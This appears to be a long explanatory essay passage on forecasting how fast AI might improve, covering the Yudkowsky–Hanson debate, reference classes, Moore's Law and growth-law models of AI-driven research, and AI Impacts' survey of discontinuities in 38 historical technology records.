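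Hanson distrusts long chains of reasoning because each uncertain step lowers the chance that the whole argument is right. If an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole argument has a 33% chance of being right. Yudkowsky replied that his case did not depend on one chain, because there were several reasons to expect a sudden rise and they need not all be true. Three independent arguments at 33% each would give a 70% chance that at least one is right. But arguments from one person about one subject are rarely independent, and if all three share a mistaken assumption, all three fail.

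One advantage of causal models is that people who disagree about a mechanism can look for evidence about its parts. There is little to measure when they disagree about whether AI is more like farming or the origin of life.

### Dropping the term, or combining the classes

Part of the quarrel is about what "outside view" means. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 that people stop using the terms "inside view" and "outside view". He had noticed people applying "outside view" to trend lines, deference to experts, distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction, and plain intuition about what is rare. One well-known model of when AI would arrive appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class. He thought this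 was harmful because reference classes had earned a good reputation from experiments, and people were extending that reputation to the other methods. He asked people to name the method they were using.

Yudkowsky commented that people would start calling everything "reference class forecasting" instead. He suggested that any comparison that fails his test of resemblance should count only as an analogy. Another commenter thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to make clear that there are others. Kokotajlo's advice is especially useful against taw's argument, because taw's 0% comes without a list of cases and so is closer to a distrust of strange ideas than to the statistic it sounds like.

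If no class is clearly right, a forecaster can average the estimates from several. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) did this for the effects of superhuman AI over fifty years. One of the classes was the arrival of a newly capable species, with estimates such as the share of large animals that died out soon after humans reached them. Freitas Groff gave some classes less weight by intuition and combined the estimates with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A single zero, such as a class like taw's would give, would make the whole result zero, so the method replaces any 0 with the next most extreme value.

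Averaging stops one convenient class from deciding the forecast, but the result still depends on the type of average and the weights. Suppose three classes give an event probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 50%. Their geometric mean is 3.7% and their ordinary average is 20%, so two careful people could use the same three classes and reach estimates more than fivefold apart. Doubling the weight of the 50% class raises the geometric mean to 7%.

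### Scoring the debaters

Hanson's rule implies that the two men's methods should be judged by their results. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 LessWrong post, tried to do this. It used only the collected debate, to avoid picking convenient quotations, and considered only predictions on which strong evidence had come in. For each prediction, it compared how much later events would have surprised each man's followers. The answer seemed fairly clear for five of them.

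| Prediction, worded as Yudkowsky's view | Whose view did better, according to the post |
|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before emulated human brains | Yudkowsky |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| An improvement in one AI project will not help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |

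The post concluded that Hanson did a little better, but allowed for anything from a tie to a clear win. It cited Yudkowsky's rough estimate that a human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The systems that transformed AI after 2012 needed far more computing power than that.

Readers disputed several of the verdicts. One thought Yudkowsky was right about exchanging knowledge, since developers mostly train each new model from scratch. Others cited experiments that merged two models by averaging their internal numbers, but someone replied that this works mainly when the models began their training together. On computing power, one reader argued that modern chips would have helped researchers in 2008 less than a modern paper on AI, and another noted that algorithms were by then improving faster than hardware. Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc looked worse to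 some readers than it did in the post. He had expected AIs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models could use ordinary writing first. One reader thought that a prediction people still argue over after the results are in may have been too vague to count as a forecast.

The post also cited the results as support for Hanson's rule about tested abstractions. His successes came from familiar economics, such as the tendency of new technologies to settle on a standard design that makes sharing easier. But one of his failures did too, in a way. He expected brain emulation first because he relied on ordinary trend projections and on veteran AI researchers, who thought hand-coded AI was many decades away. The three-to-two score is also closer than it looks, because exchanging knowledge and sharing improvements are nearly the same question.

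Yudkowsky wrote in the debate that it would count somewhat against his view if researchers, rather than the AI itself, improved an AI fairly smoothly to average human ability. Language models reached that level on many tasks in much this way.

None of this settles the disagreement that mattered most to them, about whether a single AI will suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put his own probability of this at under 1% and Yudkowsky's at over 10%. At exactly 1% and 10%, even if no such jump ever happened, that would favor Hanson by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

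## Moore's Law: would the trend hold if AI did the research?

Computer chips, unlike farming or prophecy, have a long record of both progress and the effort behind it. Moore's Law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or every 18 months in a popular version. Anyone who extends this trend for many decades assumes that it would hold even if AI, rather than people, designed the chips.

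Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has written several books about a coming singularity, once drew a chart that extended the historical trend until a $1,000 computer was as powerful as a human brain, then a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times. Yudkowsky recalls asking him why a trend produced by human engineers would continue unchanged among minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil answered that those minds were what would keep it going. He also seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them, which would keep the doubling time the same.

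Yudkowsky dates this reply to 2001 and says it would be unfair to treat an impromptu answer as Kurzweil's settled view. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil claims to find "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so he did not expect the doubling time to stay constant.

Yudkowsky offers an extreme case to people who would still extend the trend unchanged. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks physics allows minds that think a million times as fast as ours. Such minds could do a year's worth of human thinking in 31 seconds, and as much as a person could do between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in about 21 hours. If they still took 18 months to produce their next chip, they would have the equivalent of 1.5 million years to think about it.

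### The Lucas critique

Economists ran into a similar problem in the 1970s. Inflation had tended to be high when unemployment was low, a relation called the Phillips curve, so it seemed that governments could raise employment by accepting higher inflation. In Yudkowsky's account, the curve came from a period when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed instead tried to push unemployment lower, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted, leaving the country with both high inflation and high unemployment.

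Expectations matter because people set wages in advance. Suppose workers accept a 2% raise because they expect prices to rise by 2%, and prices then rise by 6%. Labor is now cheaper relative to what employers sell, so they hire more workers. Once workers expect 6% inflation and get 6% raises, the same inflation creates no extra jobs.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a pattern in people's behavior can change when the policy they are responding to changes. He concluded that anyone predicting the effect of a new policy should model the things it won't change, such as preferences, technology and resources. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

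Moore's Law might not hold if AI did the research, because it relates chip progress to time and not to the research that produces it. A plot of transistor counts by year doesn't show how much effort engineers put in or how hard their work had become. The same straight line could come from constant effort on a problem of constant difficulty, or from a growing number of engineers working on a problem that kept getting harder. These two explanations lead to different forecasts once AI joins the work.

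The critique implies that a trend may break, but not in which direction. Yudkowsky thinks the direction is obvious for chips, because faster engineers should make faster progress unless chips happen to become much harder to build just as AIs start building them. He sees no reason to expect that coincidence.

### Faster chips, faster researchers

Yudkowsky illustrates the point with an extrapolation that he calls naive. Suppose researchers who work at a constant speed double computing speed every 18 months. If the researchers run on computers, the first doubling makes them twice as fast, and they do the next 18 months' work in nine months.

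| Doubling | Speed of the researchers | Months it takes | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2nd | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3rd | 4 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| 4th | 8 | 2.25 | 33.75 |
| 10th | 512 | 0.035 (about a day) | 35.96 |

The total approaches 36 months without ever passing it, so computing speed would become infinite after three years.

The same idea fits in one equation. Let y be the thinking time that the researchers have accumulated. Computing speed grows exponentially with thinking time, so it equals e^y in suitable units, and thinking time accumulates as fast as the computers run:

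dy/dt = e^y

The solution is y = −log(c − t), where c is a constant. Computing speed is then 1/(c − t), a hyperbola that reaches infinity at time c. For an 18-month doubling time, c is about 26 months. This is earlier than 36 months because the equation assumes the researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately, while in the table they wait for a full doubling.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a version of this argument in 1985. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells it with a first doubling that takes two years, so speed becomes infinite after four. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the improvement need not be exponential for this to happen. If the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, the generations take 18, 4.5, 2 months and so on, and the total stays below 30 months. If it is only n times as fast,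 they take 18, 9, 6, 4.5 months and so on, and the total grows without limit, so computers never reach infinite speed in a finite time. Moravec writes in his notes, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, that he had expected tame behavior in the region where the boundary between these two kinds of growth lies.

Yudkowsky offers the 36 months as a reason to expect much faster progress, not as a forecast. When he was seventeen, he used to ask what would happen to Moore's Law when computers did the research. By 2013 he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware, and pointed out that single-processor speed had almost stopped rising in 2004.

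He also thought an AI would spread onto existing computers or improve its own code rather than wait for a new chip factory, because small, quick gains compound. An investment that returns 1.001-fold in an hour can beat one that returns 100-fold in a year, since reinvesting the hourly gains for a year yields more than 6,000 times the original stake.

### Fitting the growth law to chips

The naive case assumes that a fixed group of researchers could have kept up the historical pace. A standard law from growth economics drops that assumption. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, and with S for research effort it reads

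dA/dt = δ S^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, which here means the density of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- S is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant for how productive researchers are.
- λ covers what economists call stepping on toes. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work, so λ is usually 1 or less. At λ = 0.75, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.68 times as fast.
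- β covers fishing out. The easy ideas go first, and a larger β means that the remaining ones get harder to find more quickly as technology advances.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ S^λ A^(−β). For this rate to stay constant while A rises, S has to rise fast enough to offset the fall in A^(−β), which represents fishing out.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divides it by the wage of college-educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, or almost 7% a year. The paper assumes that chip density grew at a steady 35% a year, compounded continuously, which doubles it every two years. Progress per researcher therefore fell 18-fold. If λ is 1, the two growth rates give β = 7/35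 = 0.2.

This value implies that if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of about three million-fold, and its growth would have slowed to less than 9% a year by then. So the steady exponential growth depended on an ever larger research effort, as one would suspect from the Lucas critique.

Among the fields where Bloom and colleagues report strictly diminishing returns to research, chips have the mildest. The 18-fold fall in chip research productivity may therefore be weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems.

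| Field | β | Researchers needed for the same growth rate after A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 0.2 | 1.15 times as many |
| Sales of listed US firms | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| US economy as a whole | 3.4 | 11 times |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 or 6.8 | 13 or 111 times |
| Corn yields | 4.5 or 7.2 | 23 or 147 times |

(The last column assumes that λ is 1, and each crop has two estimates of β.) Research productivity in chips fell quickly because firms added many researchers, who used up the available ideas sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was high enough to make the extra research worthwhile.

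If the researchers run on the chips, S rises in proportion to A. The right side of the law becomes a multiple of A^(1+λ−β), and growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β. Kurzweil's impromptu suggestion that difficulty would keep pace with the machines' ability amounts to setting λ equal to β. For chips, λ is much larger. With β = 0.2 in Yudkowsky's table, each doubling would be 15% harder than the last, while the researchers would be twice as fast. The doublings would take 18, 10.3, 5.9 months and so on, reaching infinity after 42 months, instead of 36 if difficulty didn't rise.

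Denser chips might let a firm run more researchers rather than faster ones, in which case some of their work would overlap. With λ at 0.75 to allow for this, the chip data give a β of about 0.15, and the total becomes 53 months. Research effort rose 26-fold by the broadest count of the industry's research and 8-fold by the narrowest, which only moves β between 0.14 and 0.22. Intel's own effort rose 347-fold, but mostly because Intel grew from a small firm, with just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, into a large one.

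Yudkowsky argued that if research became harder smoothly and steeply enough to prevent an intelligence explosion, human engineers could never have kept up exponential growth, which they did. His argument holds for chips, where technology grew about five times as fast as research effort, but not as a general rule. US research effort has grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s, while productivity, the usual measure of technology for a whole economy, has grown by only about 1.5% a year. Productivity still grew exponentially for decades with a β far above 1, because the number of researchers kept rising.

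The ratio of the two growth rates is called the returns to research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows Bloom and colleagues in defining it as r = λ/β, which is about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the economy. The paper adds that good estimates for frontier AI are hard to obtain.

A low r rules out an explosion that feeds on itself, but progress can still be very fast if research effort grows for other reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the law to technology as a whole with λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, which gives an r of 0.31. In its scenario, AI multiplies the number of effective researchers about fivefold a year for a decade, and technology reaches around 50 times its starting level. At the usual pace, that would take more than 300 years.

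### One curve for every case?

Chips are one of about a dozen precedents that Yudkowsky lists for the returns on thinking, computing or research. They behave very differently.

| Case | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed chess program | Exponentially more computing power | A steady rise in playing strength |
| Intel's processors | Exponentially more money and research hours | Computing power that doubled faster than the cost |
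| Human ancestors | Similar spans of evolution | Large gains in ability each time |
| Science | Papers that doubled about every 27 years | Perhaps no more change in 1970–2010 than in 1930–1970 |
| Books in Europe | The printing press | A rise faster than exponential |

Both sides of the debate could play "reference class tennis" with the list, each citing the cases that favor it, but Yudkowsky concludes that no single law governs all the cases. He also rejects using the share of curves that are exponential as a base rate, because the curve for AI is not a random draw from the same set. Each case is evidence about its own mix of causes, and a good theory would have to fit all of them.

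Even within one field, the curve depends on which input changes. The chess row holds the program fixed and adds hardware. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated around 2,700. By Yudkowsky's figures, a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power, because programmers had found better algorithms.

Whether research is getting harder also depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, with 400 extra points multiplying a player's odds of winning by ten. Steady progress in rating points is therefore exponential progress in odds, and it is hard to say which measure is more natural. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment from an economic research group in Washington, makes a similar complaint about the chip data. Chips had become some 32 million times as dense since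 the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added vastly more transistors than the first, and the comment sees no reason for surprise that it took about 25 times as many researchers. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this when they say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

The choice of scale matters less for the feedback loop than for the wording. To forecast the loop, one needs to know how much extra research a new chip makes possible and how much that research improves the next chip, and relabeling the axis changes neither. But the growth law still requires a choice of reference class. Its β differs for chips, wheat and the whole economy, so until a new field has its own data, a forecaster must decide which of them it will resemble.

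### Can difficulty be fitted to anything?

Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can count difficulty the way they count transistors, so people can assign it whatever value makes the equation balance. He answered with the million-fold speed-up. Anyone who agrees that chip design would then take less than 18 months has accepted that the trend in calendar time depends on the engineers, even if nobody can say exactly how.

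The data collected since then have only partly clarified the role of difficulty. Two steady growth rates determine only the ratio λ/β, and leave no further information for testing the law. Suppose one economist believes λ = 1 and β = 0.2, and another believes λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Both pairs of values fit the history of chips equally well. But if AI raised research effort tenfold overnight, the first economist would expect progress to speed up tenfold at once, and the second only 3.2-fold. Bloom and colleagues say there is no consensus on λ. They also think λ may be lower when research effort expands suddenly than when it expands gradually, and AI might cause a sudden expansion.

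The steady trend also may not reflect the difficulty of the work at all. Yudkowsky mentions that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to deliver what the industry expected from Moore's Law, which would hide irregular changes in difficulty. Bloom and colleagues likewise note that research programs often treat the doubling as a target. If firms mainly want to hit a target, some might respond to cheap AI researchers by cutting their budgets and keeping the same schedule. Competition would discourage this, since a chip maker that beat the schedule could take its rivals' customers.

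These doubts reduce confidence in any particular estimate of the speed-up, but they give little support to a forecast of no speed-up. For that forecast to be right, rising difficulty, duplicated work or smaller budgets would have to cancel the extra research effort almost exactly.

### Factories and experiments

Chip making also depends on machinery, and a factory does not run a million times faster because its designers think faster. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously. He notes that astronomers who worked twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time, as particle physicists do for accelerators, while mathematicians are limited almost entirely by their own thinking. For other fields, he asks whether the lab closes at night. Most labs do, leaving instruments unused, which implies that the researchers' brains are the scarce resource.

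That test describes the present balance. Once thinking becomes very fast, instruments become the bottleneck, and faster ones would take time to build even as more money went into them. Yudkowsky accepts that this could slow an intelligence explosion, but he doubts the delay would look long from outside, because a superintelligence could extract far more from existing data and find quicker ways to act. For example, he argued that if thought alone could predict the structure of proteins, molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) would probably follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction in 2020, and such machines have not followed. This counts only mildly against him, because AlphaFold is a specialized program and nothing like the superintelligence he meant, but it does show that solving the intellectual part of a problem can leave much of the work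 undone.

The chip data have the same problem. Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of "researchers" by dividing research budgets by a wage, but those budgets also paid for equipment and materials. Software that did the work of more researchers without adding equipment or materials would increase only part of S.

Ord gives the mathematical form of this objection. He calls the time one pass through the feedback loop takes the generation time, and proves that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless that time shrinks toward zero fast enough. If the generation time has a minimum, growth can't do this however large the improvement per generation. He thinks a minimum is very likely, because some steps take seconds, such as rewriting the software around an AI model, while others take decades, such as developing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips. He expects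 growth to accelerate while AI shortens the loop, become a much faster exponential once the loop can't get shorter, and finally level off.

How much faster progress would be depends on how much of the research time is spent thinking. Suppose that a doubling initially takes 18 months, 12 for thinking and six for building and testing, and that each doubling halves the thinking time but leaves the rest unchanged. Successive doublings would take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, approaching six. After ten years there would have been 16 doublings, a 65,000-fold improvement, compared with 100-fold under the old trend. If building and testing instead took 17 of the first 18 months, there would be just under seven doublings in ten years, slightly more than the 6.7 under the old trend.

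## Sudden jumps in 38 records of past technology

The history of chips bears on how fast AI might improve once AI does the research. Whether progress will jump above its earlier trend is a separate question, and the most direct evidence on it is how often other technologies have jumped. The *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined how often this has happened. Katja Grace and her colleagues there kept adding cases until 2020.

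### Turning a jump into years

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of inventions or trends that might contain a jump. Some came from questions they posted on Facebook and Quora, some from people hoping to win a bounty, and others from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt steps. For each suggestion they investigated, they looked for historical data on something the invention should have improved. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, one measure was pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day.

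AI Impacts had no formal rule for choosing which measures to study, as its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains. It favored measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which it could find data. It left out measures where a jump would mean nothing, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

At each point in a record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and worked out how long it would have taken to produce the same advance. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and then a new invention takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so this is a 95-year jump. For exponential trends, they counted doublings instead of units.

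The researchers called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning it clearly broke with a well-established trend. If a record is sparse or erratic, the next point is hard to predict, so a point a century ahead of the best guess may not be remarkable.

Two of their conventions affect the count. They assumed that trends were linear or exponential unless the data very clearly had another shape. When progress sped up, they kept comparing new points with the old, slower trend until the third point of the faster trend, so one change of pace could be counted as two jumps.

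### What they found

The finished investigation covered 38 records in 21 areas. Twenty of the records had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a century. There were 88 jumps, of which 39 were large but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, which appeared in 12 records.

| Event | Record | Approximate jump, in years |
|---|---|---|
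| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
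| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from smooth progress that crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the transatlantic flight this way. The Wright brothers' first plane could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes got faster while their range grew. By 1919, when a plane could cross the ocean without stopping, it was about four times as fast as the best liner.

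The missile is an even clearer case, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The first one to get across was therefore bound to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump. So a jump in one record doesn't always surprise people who follow several.

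Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace noticed sharp changes in the rate in 15 of the 38 records, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 material, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is real, a jump in AI would be evidence that fast progress will follow. The rate can also change without a clear jump. European book production doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, but the data are too noisy for any single point to stand out.

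### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

The atomic bomb, which people often cite as proof that technology can jump, was a sudden jump in explosive power by weight. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT to roughly twice its power, doubling about once every 500 years. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki was about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, a further 11 or so doublings that would have taken some 5,600 years at the old pace. With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years, and other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000.

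The cost of explosive energy shows no such gain.

| Explosive | Cost of energy equal to a ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | 5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | 10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of one more bomb | 16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, including development | 111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | 400 |

The first atomic bombs probably did not suddenly make explosive power cheaper. The large savings came over the following decades. The evidence is weak, because the cost figures for conventional explosives cover only the explosive material, while those for nuclear weapons cover the whole weapon, and there are too few early prices to show a trend.

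Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considered two reasons why cost might change more smoothly than power. The first is that projects get cheaper every year and people carry out each one as soon as it is worth doing, so nobody finds a huge bargain. She rejected this explanation for the bomb because even physicists had generally thought a bomb was impossible a few years earlier, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. The second is that people search hardest for improvements in the things they care about most, and find many small ones.

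Her own counterexample makes this less reassuring. One plane could carry an atomic bomb, but delivering the same explosive power in small bombs took many planes and crews, which seem to have cost much more than the bombs did. So the cost of destroying a city, which an air force cares about more, may have fallen suddenly even though the cost of explosive power did not.

### Ship size and the shape of the trend

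In ship records, the size of a jump can depend heavily on the choice of trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* follows the largest British warships from 1637 to 1876. Assuming growth was linear at first and exponential later, their cargo capacity had 11 jumps of more than ten years and their weight had six. The biggest was HMS *Warrior* in 1860, one of the first armored warships with an iron hull, whose capacity was 77 years ahead of the trend.

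But capacity fits a hyperbola better:

capacity = (1/(c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants, and the hyperbola reaches infinity in about 1869. None of the warships appeared more than ten years earlier than the hyperbola predicts. This is partly automatic, because the hyperbola predicts ships of every size by 1869, so a ship built in 1860 can be at most about nine years early. The hyperbola was also a bad forecast, since ships did not become infinitely large.

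Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship launched in 1858, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. It was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend in warship capacity but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic trend. In *Discontinuous Progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere used the ship's length instead and estimated a jump of about 40 years.

Measuring length instead of volume is not enough to explain a tenfold difference, because if ships keep the same proportions and grow exponentially, the jump is the same number of years by either measure. The choice of earlier ships and the way of extending their trend must also matter. The exponential trend implied that a ship as big as the *Great Eastern* would not appear until 2274. Another ship exceeded its length in 1899 and its gross tonnage in 1901, so Sempere's figure of 40 years was far closer to the time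 the rest of the industry took to catch up. A jump equal to several centuries of progress at the earlier rate can put a technology only a few decades ahead if progress is about to speed up anyway.

### Chess programs and AlexNet

Only two of the areas concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by having them play one another on standard computers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best program's rating rose at a nearly constant rate from 1984 to 2018. The most noticeable exception was a four-year jump in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 took the lead just as the association moved some programs to faster machines. The jump therefore reflects both better software and better hardware.

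AlexNet was the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label pictures. It mislabeled 16.4% of the images, while every team in 2010 and 2011 had mislabeled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the improvement at three years of progress at the previous rate when measured by the error rate, four years by its logarithm, and six by its reciprocal.

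This is weak evidence that AlexNet was unremarkable, because the earlier trend consists of two years' results and a ten-year jump in the plain error rate was barely possible. AlexNet's three-year jump came a year after the last contest, so it amounted to four years' progress at the old pace of about two percentage points a year. A ten-year jump would have required 11 years' progress, or nearly 24 points, which would have left almost no errors.

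A ten-year jump is a high threshold in a fast-moving field. If some measure of AI ability doubles every year, a ten-year jump multiplies it by more than 1,000. A single system that improved it 32-fold within a year would count as a four-year jump (five years of progress at the usual rate, less the year that passed). It would not make the list, even though its users would notice the improvement. Both AI records also end well before the systems of 2026.

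### Where the jumps are

AI Impacts sorted the records by what they measure. A feature is desirable but is not the technology's whole purpose, like the size of a ship. A performance measure is close to that purpose, like the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day.

| Kind of measure | Records | Jumps of over 10 years, per record | Records with a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
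| Technical features, such as the brightness of a light source | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

Engineers can often push one feature a long way if they sacrifice others. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in 1918, sent its shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. But the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a weapon may have been possible for some time before anyone wanted it. The giant steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years.

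Famous inventions often caused little sudden change in the outcomes people cared about. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. Whitney's cotton gin may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend in cotton cleaned per person, but the earlier data are poor, and it is unclear whether the cost of cleaning fell suddenly.

The pattern is plausible, but the sample makes it look better established than it is. Four overlapping records of tall structures and two of British warships account for between 37 and 49 of the 88 jumps. Only three records measured overall value, such as the real price of books. None of them had a jump, but overall value was also the hardest thing to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed one.

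If the pattern extends to AI, scores on a single test should jump more often than AI's value to its users does.

### How common are jumps in general?

Twelve of the 38 records, or 32%, had a large robust jump. AI Impacts calls this share at best a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because the researchers were looking for jumps. People suggest a technology when they have heard of a sudden breakthrough in it, so the list includes few smooth records. The true share could still be higher, because the researchers studied some records for only part of their history and did not count a jump as robust when the data before it were poor.

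Sempere tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. After reading about each one, usually on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He judged that 12 of the 50 technologies, or 24%, had a big discontinuity.

He judged "big" by impression and gave no number of years. He guessed that a third of the 12 would pass the stricter test of being large and robust, which leaves four in 50, or 8%. AI Impacts had already investigated seven of the technologies in which he saw a plausible big jump, and had found a large, robust jump in three of them. At that rate, about five of his 12 would pass, close to his guess of four.

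For the technologies with a big jump, he calculated how long the jump took to arrive, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The average, excluding printing, was 88 years, or roughly a 1% chance of a big jump each year. For AI, he raised the probability of a large robust jump from about 10% to 30%, but said he had no principled method for doing so.

### The argument that AGI needs a special reason

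AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, first published in 2018, puts the burden of proof on people who expect a jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. It argues that large jumps are very rare in technology as a whole, so these people need a reason to think AGI is different. AI Impacts reviewed the proposed reasons and found none convincing, though it called the question open.

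One argument for expecting a sudden jump in AI is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm. If so, researchers might find it in one step and make an enormous gain at once. AI Impacts replies that many inventions have been simple, yet jumps have been rare. It would change its mind if intelligence turned out to be unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and if simple inventions were shown to cause jumps.

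Developers can copy any software, so the ability to run many copies of the first AGI is not in itself another reason to expect a sudden leap in the world's supply of intelligence. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without causing a jump, because it replaces a slightly worse player that was already on them. Copying would have dramatic effects if the first AGI were far better than the AI before it, but in that case the jump would have happened when the AGI was built, before anyone copied it.

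Good's intelligence explosion is also on the list, although AI Impacts notes that it would not strictly be a discontinuity. The group replies that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate everything else. AI Impacts would find the argument strong if measurements of the loop predicted very fast growth. The growth law that economists have fitted to chips is the kind of model the group had in mind, but chips are only one part of the loop.

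Thresholds might also cause sudden jumps. A slightly better boat may be the first to reach the next island, and a slightly better AI may be the first to beat human workers. AI Impacts responds with the example of an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets pass 500 meters per second. Manufacturers would pay up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so they might reach it early. The speed of guns would then jump without a jump in their value for money. Human workers differ widely in skill and do many different tasks, so AI would overtake them at different times.

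The first AGI might also begin at a high level in some respect. The first airplane was already 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build one the size of an albatross first. A self-driving car that is safe enough to be allowed on the road may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts thinks such leaps are usually unimportant. If a new ability mattered a great deal, it would show up in some broader measure that people were already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. (The page also discusses an argument from human evolution, which later became central to the debate.)

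Most of these replies have the same structure: many technologies share the property in question, few technologies jump, so the property rarely causes jumps. This reasoning works well for copying, because there is so much software to look at. It is less convincing for simple ideas, because nobody sorted the 38 records by how simple the inventions were.

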